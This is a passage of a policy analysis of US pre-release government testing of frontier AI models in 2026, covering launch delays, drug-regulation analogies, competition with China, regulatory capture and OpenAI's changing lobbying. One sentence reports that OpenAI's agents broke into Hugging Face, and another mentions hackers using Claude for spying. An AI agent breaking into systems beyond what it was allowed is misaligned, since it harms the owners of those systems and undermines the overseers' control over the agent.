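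The wait also shrinks if the government tests at the same time as the developer. If officials need 30 days and the developer's own tests have 21 days left, starting together delays the launch by 9 days instead of 30. For this reason, the wait may have delayed GPT-5.6 less than the headlines suggested. On 26 June, when OpenAI began the limited release, Fortune reported that human testers would spend two more weeks attacking the model before launch. The public release came 13 days later, on 9 July. Those tests would have filled almost the whole delay, though OpenAI may have planned them only because it had to wait anyway.

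If testing starts early, the testers see an unfinished model and may have to repeat some of their work. Testing by several governments could also add delay. Axios reported in May that people in the industry were unsure whether a lab that had given a model to Washington could also give it to allied countries for their own tests. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed this as unanswered in October. UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release that summer, so testing by both countries can be possible. But if governments had to test one after another, three 30-day tests would add up to the 90 days that the industry had resisted.

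### What users lose

A user who has to wait for a new model can keep using the old one, so the loss is only the difference between them. On Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap between closed and open-weight models equals 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, a 30-day wait leaves users about 2 points behind. This would hardly matter to someone drafting emails, but it could matter a great deal to a hospital trying to fix its software before criminals attack it. The executive order partly allows for this by giving selected defenders early access.

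The wait can also produce a better model. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not say what had changed, and he had reason to be polite about officials who would also see his next model.

Losing a model already in use is much worse than waiting for a new one. In June, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for 19 days. De Mooy writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that universities, health systems and banks discovered without warning that the government could cut off a supplier they relied on. A scheduled test before release avoids most of this harm because nobody has built anything on the model. The June shutdown is therefore better evidence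 of the harm done by having no settled procedure than of the harm done by testing.

### Evidence from drug approval

Economists have studied the cost of testing before sale most closely in medicine. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended a rule that let a drug go on sale if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period.

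Companies introduced roughly 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman attributed essentially the whole fall to the law, and calculated that the net harm to patients was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their spending on drugs.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in countries that had not passed such a law. They also objected that a simple tally counts a slight variation on an existing pill the same as a breakthrough. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, but more in the United States. That suggests the law caused only part of the fall.

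Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency works to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed their data.

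The findings on review speed apply to AI better than Peltzman's does. Funding more testers can shorten the wait without making the test worse, while a hard deadline may lead officials to pass a model they would otherwise have examined for longer. Peltzman measured drugs that companies never developed, mainly because the required trials took years and were expensive. A 30-day test that costs a few million dollars is unlikely to make a lab abandon a model it has spent billions on. The lab might do so if the test could lead to a long block on release, because it would then risk the whole investment.

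The comparison with drug review is also limited because a developer may update a model several times before testers finish with the first version, whereas one drug review covers decades of sales. If every change needed a new 30-day test, a security fix like the one OpenAI made to ChatGPT Agent within a day would reach customers a month late, so a rule would have to let developers release such fixes immediately.

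### China and open-weight models

A rule that delays American labs does not delay their Chinese competitors. Silicon Valley companies used this argument against the May draft, according to The Next Web, and Trump gave it as his reason for calling off the signing. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) repeated it in June after the limits on GPT-5.6, warning that such restrictions could help Chinese companies develop competing models and sell them abroad. Open-weight models strengthen the argument because anyone can download one that no government has tested.

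The size of the American lead weakens the argument against a short wait. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were never less than four months behind. A 30-day wait would equal about a quarter of that smallest gap, and a 90-day wait about three-quarters. The wait also delays sales rather than research, and during it American officials have a model that their Chinese counterparts lack. But the lead could shrink, and the gap on a general index may differ from the gap in a particular skill such as hacking.

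Critics also say that a gate is pointless if an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability will appear about four months later. That is a good reason not to rely on a gate alone. But an early test makes it possible to identify the danger and warn the people who need to act, and four months is long enough for them to repair a lot of software.

Congress could also apply the rule to every frontier model sold in the United States, wherever its developer is based, as the EU's AI Act does in Europe. A Chinese company would then have to submit its model for testing or give up American customers. The rule would work for paid services but much less well for downloadable models. It could still bind the cloud companies that host those models, and few large businesses would want to run one illegally. The rule wouldn't stop customers in Brazil or Indonesia from buying the untested Chinese model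 on the day it came out.

Rules for government purchasing, which OpenAI's blueprint includes, are a gentler method. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the law firm Taft expects that the classified benchmark might inform future purchasing standards. An agency can refuse to buy an untested model without banning it for anyone else. Purchasing rules put no pressure on developers that do not want federal customers, which presumably include most Chinese labs.

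Testing might even help American companies sell their models. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that large businesses may hesitate to use the latest models if they cannot tell whether doing so will expose them to serious risks. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, Victoria Espinel, head of a software trade group, welcomed the June order's voluntary, phased approach. But nobody has shown that buyers pay more for a model that a government has tested, or choose it over a cheaper Chinese one. An American intelligence agency's involvement might also make foreign buyers suspicious. And a test is unlikely to win customers' trust if its criteria and results are secret, as they largely are under the present framework.

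A similar rule in China would answer the competitive objection most directly. WIRED reported that the signed order would let Bessent begin exploring talks with Beijing about one. Each government would need a way to check that the other was testing its labs' models, and neither would be keen to let the other's officials examine its labs' best models. Until there is an agreement, competition with China is a good reason to keep an American test short and run it alongside the developer's own, but a much weaker reason to have no test, unless China's lag falls to a few weeks.

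## Whether the rules would protect the largest companies

A $5 million test is a minor expense for OpenAI or Google, but it could take half of a start-up's annual profit. Critics of Altman's 2023 proposal suspected that a licensing agency would mainly protect the biggest labs from competition. They called this regulatory capture, a term that covers two problems. One is that a rule may cost more to follow than small rivals can afford, even if nobody intended it. The other is that a regulator may come to depend on the companies it regulates for staff, methods, data and money, until it serves them instead of the public. Fixing one problem may not fix the other, because the first tends to come from rules that are too strict and the second tends to produce rules that are too weak.

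### The cost barrier

In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, because a few companies that each stand to gain a lot will lobby harder than millions of consumers who each stand to lose a little. Above all, established companies often want control over who may compete with them. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

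A rule can protect the largest companies regardless of who wrote it. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a testing law costs every developer $5 million a year because the tests are the same no matter how many customers a model has.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50m | $50bn |
| Profit before the rule, at a 20% margin | $10m | $10bn |
| Cost of complying | $5m | $5m |
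| Cost as a share of revenue | 10% | 0.01% |
| Cost as a share of profit | 50% | 0.05% |

The large firm does not automatically gain from this. If the small firm closes and a fifth of its customers move to the large one, the large firm earns an extra $2 million in profit, which is less than it pays to comply. Three such rivals would have to close before the extra profit exceeded that cost. The large firm would gain more if the rules kept a future competitor from starting, but nobody can estimate how much.

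In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why rules like this often have sincere supporters as well. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers liked because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that campaigners sincerely worried about a new technology can focus lawmakers on its harms, and that industry lobbyists can then shape the resulting rules to serve their own interests.

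Yandle's theory predicts who will support a rule, but it cannot show whether the rule is good. Bootleggers may profit from a ban on Sunday liquor sales whether or not it reduces drunkenness. A large lab's support for a testing law is a good reason to read the law closely, especially the parts that decide whom it covers.

### Dependence on the labs

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, a regulator that knows less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few companies. All three hold for frontier AI. Policymakers who recognise that they know too little turn to experts, most of whom work for companies with a stake in the advice.

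Government testing can come to favor the largest companies without anyone taking a bribe. A testing agency might have ten staff, six of them hired from two labs, and run its tests on software that one of those labs wrote. The staff would tend to look for the dangers their old employers taught them to look for, and their reliance on the labs for access would add to the pressure.

### The critics of 2023

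Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published one of the fullest replies to Altman a month after his testimony. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued that criminals would train models without a licence, and that governments would have to monitor data centres ever more closely to catch them as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train. A licence based on computing power would therefore work for a few years at most.

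Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to concentration in the AI industry. If thousands of products run on one company's model, they share its security flaws, and if the model rejects a job applicant once, every employer may reject them. A few companies would also decide what chatbots can say to most of the public. They regarded the lobbying for licences as itself a form of regulatory capture, and expected licensed companies to dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. They wanted a varied group of academics, companies and non-profits to develop and evaluate the best models.

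The two arguments can both be true if honest start-ups obey the law and criminals ignore it, which would be the worst outcome. Otherwise they seem to conflict, since a licence that nobody can enforce would not keep competitors out. The point about time has held up well, since the four-month lag of open-weight models is far shorter than the few years the two men allowed. But their cost estimates are for a fixed level of ability, and a frontier model is still enormously expensive to train.

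Neither man opposes outside testing. In 2024 they joined other researchers in asking labs to promise not to sue independent evaluators or close their accounts. The same year they argued that safety is not a property of a model by itself, because harm depends on how people use the model. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) favors making society more resilient, partly through better incident reporting, over restricting who may have the technology.

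Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source models and were encouraging fears of human extinction to get laws that would protect them from that competition. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Hassabis of lobbying for regulatory capture. He thought the real catastrophe would be regulation driving out open models and leaving a few companies in control of AI.

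Ng and LeCun have both kept to this view. They opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Ng, who wants governments to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology, was disappointed in 2025 when Congress dropped a proposed ban on new state AI laws. Later that year, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign, and LeCun told an alarmed senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. LeCun has since left Meta to start his own company.

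LeCun and Ng are right that a strict test would affect open-weight models most. A closed lab whose model fails can add a filter and try again, but this is little use to an open-weight developer because anyone who downloads the model can remove the filter. The same test may therefore delay a closed lab by two weeks but stop an open-weight developer permanently, even if the government runs it free of charge.

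Other critics thought a licence would do too little. A commentary published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, called licensing insufficient, especially if it covered only models above a certain scale.

### What researchers have found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of the question, suggests that the critics of 2023 were worried about the less likely kind of capture. It defines capture as a policy that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest, so a costly rule that nobody in the industry asked for would not count. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with policy experts, mostly in the United States, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose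 models.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it. One said barriers to entry were not yet a goal because the labs were not yet making a profit on their products. Another thought the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since any company that can afford such a run can afford to comply.

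The experts also named the channels through which companies exert influence:

| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials see | 9 |
| Social or technical status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

These are informed opinions from a small group, and most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American policy. One reason for discounting the cost barrier no longer applies, because the largest labs now earn billions of dollars a year and have markets to defend. The point about training costs still holds for new frontier models, but not for a small company that modifies an existing open-weight model, and a badly drafted rule might cover such a company too.

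Wei and colleagues add that accusations of capture can also be self-serving, and give LeCun's as one example. LeCun worked for Meta, which published open-weight models and so would have gained if lawmakers had agreed with him.

Lobbying figures support the concern about unequal access. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. But the count does not measure whether the lobbyists changed anything.

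Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 substantial comments sent to federal agencies on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies' comments contained fewer citations for their length than other people's, whereas more would be expected if companies were swamping officials with technical material. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little sign of capture through public comments alone, but they did not study private meetings, which more of the experts interviewed considered important.

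The other study reached a much gloomier conclusion. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways in which companies influence regulation and found 249 instances of them in 100 news stories. The stories covered the EU's negotiations over its AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. One of the most common methods was trying to frame the debate, for example by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. But the count includes alleged breaches of copyright and privacy law, and a company can make an argument without winning it. The study is therefore good evidence that companies try to shape the rules, but weaker evidence that they succeed.

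### Thresholds, tests, money and staff

A testing law is most exposed to influence at the points where someone has to make a choice that the public will hardly notice.

The threshold decides which companies must take part. A large lab could push for a low threshold to burden its rivals or a high one to exempt itself. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the computing-power threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would qualify as advanced. Small companies also lobby to avoid rules. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it.

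Whoever writes the tests can favour a company without naming it. Suppose the standard requires a filter that screens every answer about viruses, and one lab has already built one. Only its rivals would need to spend months building their own. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn what they already do into law so that competitors have to match it. When Senator Kennedy asked Altman for a list of tests in 2023, Altman described OpenAI's own process, which a committee in a hurry might have copied into a bill.

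Payment matters because evaluators want to be hired again. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe two usual arrangements, in which a lab either invites outside evaluators in or commissions and pays them. Either way the lab controls the terms, often including how long the work may take and what the evaluators may publish. Several of the authors work for evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in what governments decide about these arrangements.

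Good evidence from pollution auditing shows that changing who chooses and pays the auditor can help. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment with several hundred industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that needed pollution audits. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figure was above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their work. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the result does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than readings of chimney emissions.

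Staffing is the hardest problem because so few people can do the work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares pay at UK AISI with pay in the European offices of the leading AI companies. UK AISI's policy jobs start at $49,000 to $74,000. Policy and legal jobs at the companies pay roughly $199,000 to $290,000, and senior technical experts can earn $422,000 or more, not counting shares. The company figures are approximate because they come from websites where employees report their own salaries.

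An official who may later want a job at a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and someone who has left a lab may still own part of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies. An evaluator with $1 million of shares would lose $50,000 if a damaging report cut their value by 5 per cent, while one with shares in a rival lab would have a reason to be too harsh. The paper recommends public registers of interests and a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. These rules are sensible, but each shrinks an already small pool of candidates. Borrowing staff from companies for a few months builds expertise but also raises doubts about loyalty, according to a policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

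### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that he had to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. A department official was vaguer, telling The Daily Signal (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026) that the department had decided to move in a different direction and had selected Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science.

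An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule might also have barred Burns, or it might have let him serve if he sold any shares he held and stayed out of decisions about his former employers. But it would have treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike, and officials would have applied it before he started. According to press accounts, only his time at Anthropic counted against him, and the administration was fighting Anthropic over military use of its models. If officials may remove an evaluator for links to a company they dislike, they can use a safeguard against industry influence to choose who judges the industry.

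The centre remained unstable afterwards. Fall resigned after three months without a public explanation, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that CAISI had been absent from some of the administration's biggest decisions on AI. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, The Information reported in October a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which is plausible, but the move would also put the people who supervise the tests much closer to the president's political staff.

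The June order against Anthropic's models shows why distance matters. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said the company had knowingly released a model that people might trick into misbehaving, while Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. A source familiar with the administration's thinking also complained that the company had not made enough effort to "appreciate the ideological differences", which should have no bearing on whether a model is dangerous.

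Britain has had a milder version of the problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that ministers changed UK AISI's mandate twice in 15 months and that members of Parliament questioned its independence. When ministers replaced "safety" with "security" in the institute's name, they also moved it away from issues that mattered to civil society groups.

### Government or private evaluators

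A government evaluator doesn't need the labs' business, but it relies on ministers to renew its budget and keep its director. A private evaluator is harder for ministers to control, but it relies on the labs as clients. The choice between them depends partly on whether a country has more to fear from its labs or its government.

Private evaluators can pay more and change their methods faster. Governments have classified knowledge, and UK AISI's work shows that a public body can also attract people who can build very demanding tests. An evaluator's skill therefore seems to depend more on its money and freedom to hire than on whether it is public or private. UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and has published far more.

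*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and that AI companies buy their services. Officials would then have to watch five or ten regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies. Hadfield and Clark admit that the regulators might collude with their customers to cheat on the government's goals. Officials would also save no effort on frontier models, since there are only about five frontier labs to watch.

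After the June shutdown, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an industry-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers fund that authority, and a federal agency supervises it. A similar body for AI would have plenty of money and expert staff, but it would be the most likely of these arrangements to depend on the largest labs.

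*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator because groups other than AI companies could capture it too. AI may threaten the livelihoods of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, and they might use the agency to protect themselves. This is a serious objection to an agency with power over every use of AI, but a weaker one to an agency that tests only for weapons and hacking risks, since lawyers, for example, have no business to protect in those areas.

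A mixed system seems best, in which government staff would run the tests that need classified knowledge and assign private evaluators from an approved list to do the rest. Stanford HAI's 2023 brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* makes a related case for outside audits under government oversight, because they would let officials check companies' claims without hugely expanding their own staff. California and Connecticut both passed laws in 2026 under which the state approves evaluators, though California's does not require any developer to use one.

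### Which designs answer which problem

| Design | Cost barrier | Dependence on the labs | Political influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt developers below $500m in revenue | Mostly removes it | No effect | No effect |
| Pay for tests from taxes | Lowers it | Ends payment by labs, but not reliance on their staff and data | Raises it, because politicians set the budget |
| Charge labs a fixed share of revenue | Lowers it | Labs pay but cannot withhold the money | Lower than with taxes, if the law fixes the rate |
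| Let the state assign evaluators | No effect | Lowers it a good deal | Some, through the approved list |
| Make staff sell shares and wait before changing sides | No effect | Lowers it, but leaves fewer candidates | Little, if the rule treats all labs alike |

The most common reply to the cost objection is to exempt small companies. California applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic's June framework uses a similar figure. With such an exemption, the small firm in the invented example would pay nothing, and a company just above the threshold would pay 1 per cent of its revenue. An exemption answers most of the critics' objections about start-ups, but it would not stop a large lab from influencing its evaluator.

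Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A new lab with billions from investors and no product yet would be exempt, which is presumably why Anthropic's framework also counts research spending. A small company with a model trained on virology data would be exempt too. A better rule would decide separately who is tested and who pays. The government could test any model that looked dangerous and charge each developer in proportion to its revenue. At 0.01 per cent, the large firm in the example would pay $5 million and the small one $5,000, though the small firm would still have to spend staff time on the test.

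Supporters of testing also reply that without outside tests, the companies would remain in charge. Most of the experts that Wei and colleagues interviewed feared a similar outcome. Start-ups would avoid some paperwork, but the public would get rules that the largest labs wrote for themselves. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to design a testing law carefully, but a weak reason not to have one.

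None of these designs helps open-weight developers, who would still find a strict test a much greater obstacle than closed labs would. Lawmakers can limit the damage to competition by blocking open models only when they pose the gravest dangers, such as giving serious help with a pathogen. For lesser harms, lawmakers would have to accept that some people will misuse open models in ways a closed lab could have stopped.

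## What OpenAI did after 2023 and how its call was read

In May 2023 Altman told senators that a government agency should be able to take away an AI company's licence. Over the next three and a half years, OpenAI resisted a safety bill in California, asked the White House for a voluntary scheme and then, in 2026, asked Congress for compulsory tests. Observers disagree about why OpenAI acted this way, and their different explanations lead them to predict different behaviour from OpenAI when the new Congress takes up a bill.

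### Europe and California, 2022 to 2024

Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. He worried that the draft might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk systems. His American proposal exempted both products, so his objection to the EU draft is easier to reconcile with his call for regulation than it first appears.

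Time magazine's June 2023 report on OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony. According to documents Time obtained from the European Commission, OpenAI argued in 2022 that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Some of the changes OpenAI wanted appeared in the text that the European Parliament approved the same month as Time's report. In Brussels, then, OpenAI wanted the heaviest duties to depend on how people used a model, much as IBM did in Washington. About eight months after that lobbying, Altman asked the Senate to put those duties on the developer.

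In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe, keep the ability to shut it down and hire an outside auditor. They would not have needed the state's permission to release a model, so the bill was milder than the licence Altman had requested. OpenAI still opposed it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in an August letter to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle national security risks. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

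Kwon's argument that regulation should be federal was reasonable, and it matched OpenAI's 2023 proposal for a federal agency. But Congress was not close to passing such a law, so opposing the state bill in practice meant choosing no rule for the time being.

### The voluntary scheme of 2025

In March 2025, while the new Trump administration was collecting ideas for its AI policy, Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership between the government and AI companies. The Commerce Department would run it, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Companies could test their models on secure federal premises and would receive classified intelligence about threats. In return, the government would make it easier for them to win federal contracts and would protect them from liability, partly by overriding state rules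 on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such a rule.

The plan offered preemption as a reward for taking part. A lab that joined would be exempt from the state's compulsory rules, and the federal scheme that replaced them would impose no requirements on it. Lehane suggested that the government coordinate technical standards for evaluating models, but he did not ask for any test that a model had to pass.

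His main reason was China. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released R1, a reasoning model that Lehane considered about as good as several American ones, and he wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He also counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, and thought American companies would have to obey the resulting laws while Chinese ones could mostly ignore them.

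In May Altman returned to the Senate, this time to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how much a European-style system of prior approval would hurt America's chances in the AI race. Altman said the harm would be very great. He wanted a single, light federal framework instead of 50 sets of state rules.

Cruz's question was as leading as Lindsey Graham's had been in 2023, and Altman again agreed with a powerful Republican. The licence Altman had described to Senator Kennedy, without prompting, was a form of prior approval. He does not seem to have told Cruz that the most dangerous models should still need one, though one could argue that he was rejecting only the European version of approval.

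In an August letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2025) recommended that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI had already done both, so it would have complied under its own proposal without doing anything new. Its agreement with CAISI did not require it to act on the testers' findings.

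OpenAI also asked California to spare small developers. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it wrote. Critics of the licence it proposed in 2023 had made the same argument. Newsom signed SB 53, the state's disclosure law, the following month.

### The return to compulsory rules

By September 2026, OpenAI said it had supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law that adds independent audits. It had also pushed to toughen a California law it had initially opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

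OpenAI had also changed what it wanted from Washington. On 3 June, a day after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed compulsory tests by CAISI with advisory results. In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that critical decisions, starting with frontier safety, should be made by "democratic governments, not solely by frontier labs". Under the blueprint, however, the lab would still decide whether to release its model.

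Lehane warned the states against "mission creep". He argued that they should not judge national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts have the skills and the access to classified systems. He objected equally to an "undefined federal process". The administration's improvised limits on GPT-5.6 had given OpenAI a practical reason to want written rules.

OpenAI's agents were then found to have broken into Hugging Face. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. He wanted it to cover the few rich frontier labs and exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers. He also said it should not become a way to restrict open-weight models.

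He also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature. They dealt with independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, chatbots used by children, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them, but Lehane wrote that it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities".

The Next Web reported that OpenAI wanted Congress to require alignment tests before deployment. Lehane's post mentioned such a test only as something OpenAI had imposed on itself before wider internal use of GPT-6 Astra. For federal law, Lehane pointed to the blueprint and asked for common testing requirements, independent assessment, incident reporting and better security. He did not ask for a licensing requirement or for officials to have the power to block a release.

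Six days later Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI supported the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require outside assessment. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the first time the company had backed a federal mandate of this kind. OpenAI does not appear to have endorsed the part of the bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend a model.

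### Speed limits in November

OpenAI went further around the midterm elections. Lehane promised new proposals for compulsory "speed limits" on the most powerful systems in an interview with VandeHei and Allen (2026) for *Behind the Curtain*. The day after the vote, he published an essay calling for enforceable safety standards and ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems, according to Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*. This is the closest OpenAI has come since 2023 to asking for a power to stop a model, though Jolyen's summary leaves it unclear who would hold that power.

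On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in an essay that developers agree not to pass certain limits until researchers are better at understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. An agreed limit would therefore be a minimum perplexity, and no lab would train a model below it until monitoring had reached a stated milestone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

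Perplexity would work better than a list of capabilities for a rule that applies before a model is finished, because a developer can track it throughout training and stop at an agreed value. But the score depends on the text that the model has to predict, so every lab would need to use the same text and keep it out of its training data. Later training can also make a model much better at long tasks, such as attacking a network, while hardly changing how well it predicts ordinary prose.

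On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in a joint post. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their proposal that labs show they have enough safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. This resembles the tests a model had to pass under the 2023 proposal, except that the labs would agree on the thresholds among themselves. Altman and Brockman did not say who would check a lab's evidence or what would happen to a lab that broke the agreement. A 2023 post they both signed gave such work to an international authority with inspectors.

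### What came back and what did not

The table compares the strictest version of the 2023 proposal, from Altman's answers to senators, with OpenAI's later positions.

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory for future models above a threshold | Voluntary | Compulsory for the most capable models |
| Test before release | The model must pass | Optional | Compulsory once CAISI has the capacity, with no pass mark |
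| Power to block | An agency could refuse or withdraw a licence | Altman opposed prior approval | None in the blueprint; in November, unspecified means of shutting systems down |
| Outside audits | Yes | Not requested | Yes, every year |
| Preemption of state laws | Not requested | Yes, as a reward for volunteering | Yes, once a federal framework exists |

In 2026 OpenAI again called for mandatory rules, testing and audits, and in some respects it now asks for more than it did in 2023. The blueprint covers models in internal use and would make the government's findings public. Lehane also wants developers to notify any organisation whose systems their models break into.

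The power to refuse permission did not return. In 2023 it had made the rest of the proposal enforceable, since a company that failed a test or an audit could lose its licence. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, said more generally in September 2026 that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) adds that a paper she co-wrote warned that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights.

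OpenAI still wants federal law to preempt state laws, as it did in 2025, but it has softened its position. In 2025 it wanted relief from state laws in exchange for a voluntary scheme. It now supports state laws until a federal law replaces them.

### Sincere concern

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's leaders are frightened of what they are building and want someone to restrain the whole industry. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, told the senators that Altman's fears seemed sincere. Marcus later changed his mind and wrote in the Guardian that Altman had probably played both him and the Senate. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column written after the posts of 30 November, concludes that maybe people should believe the companies.

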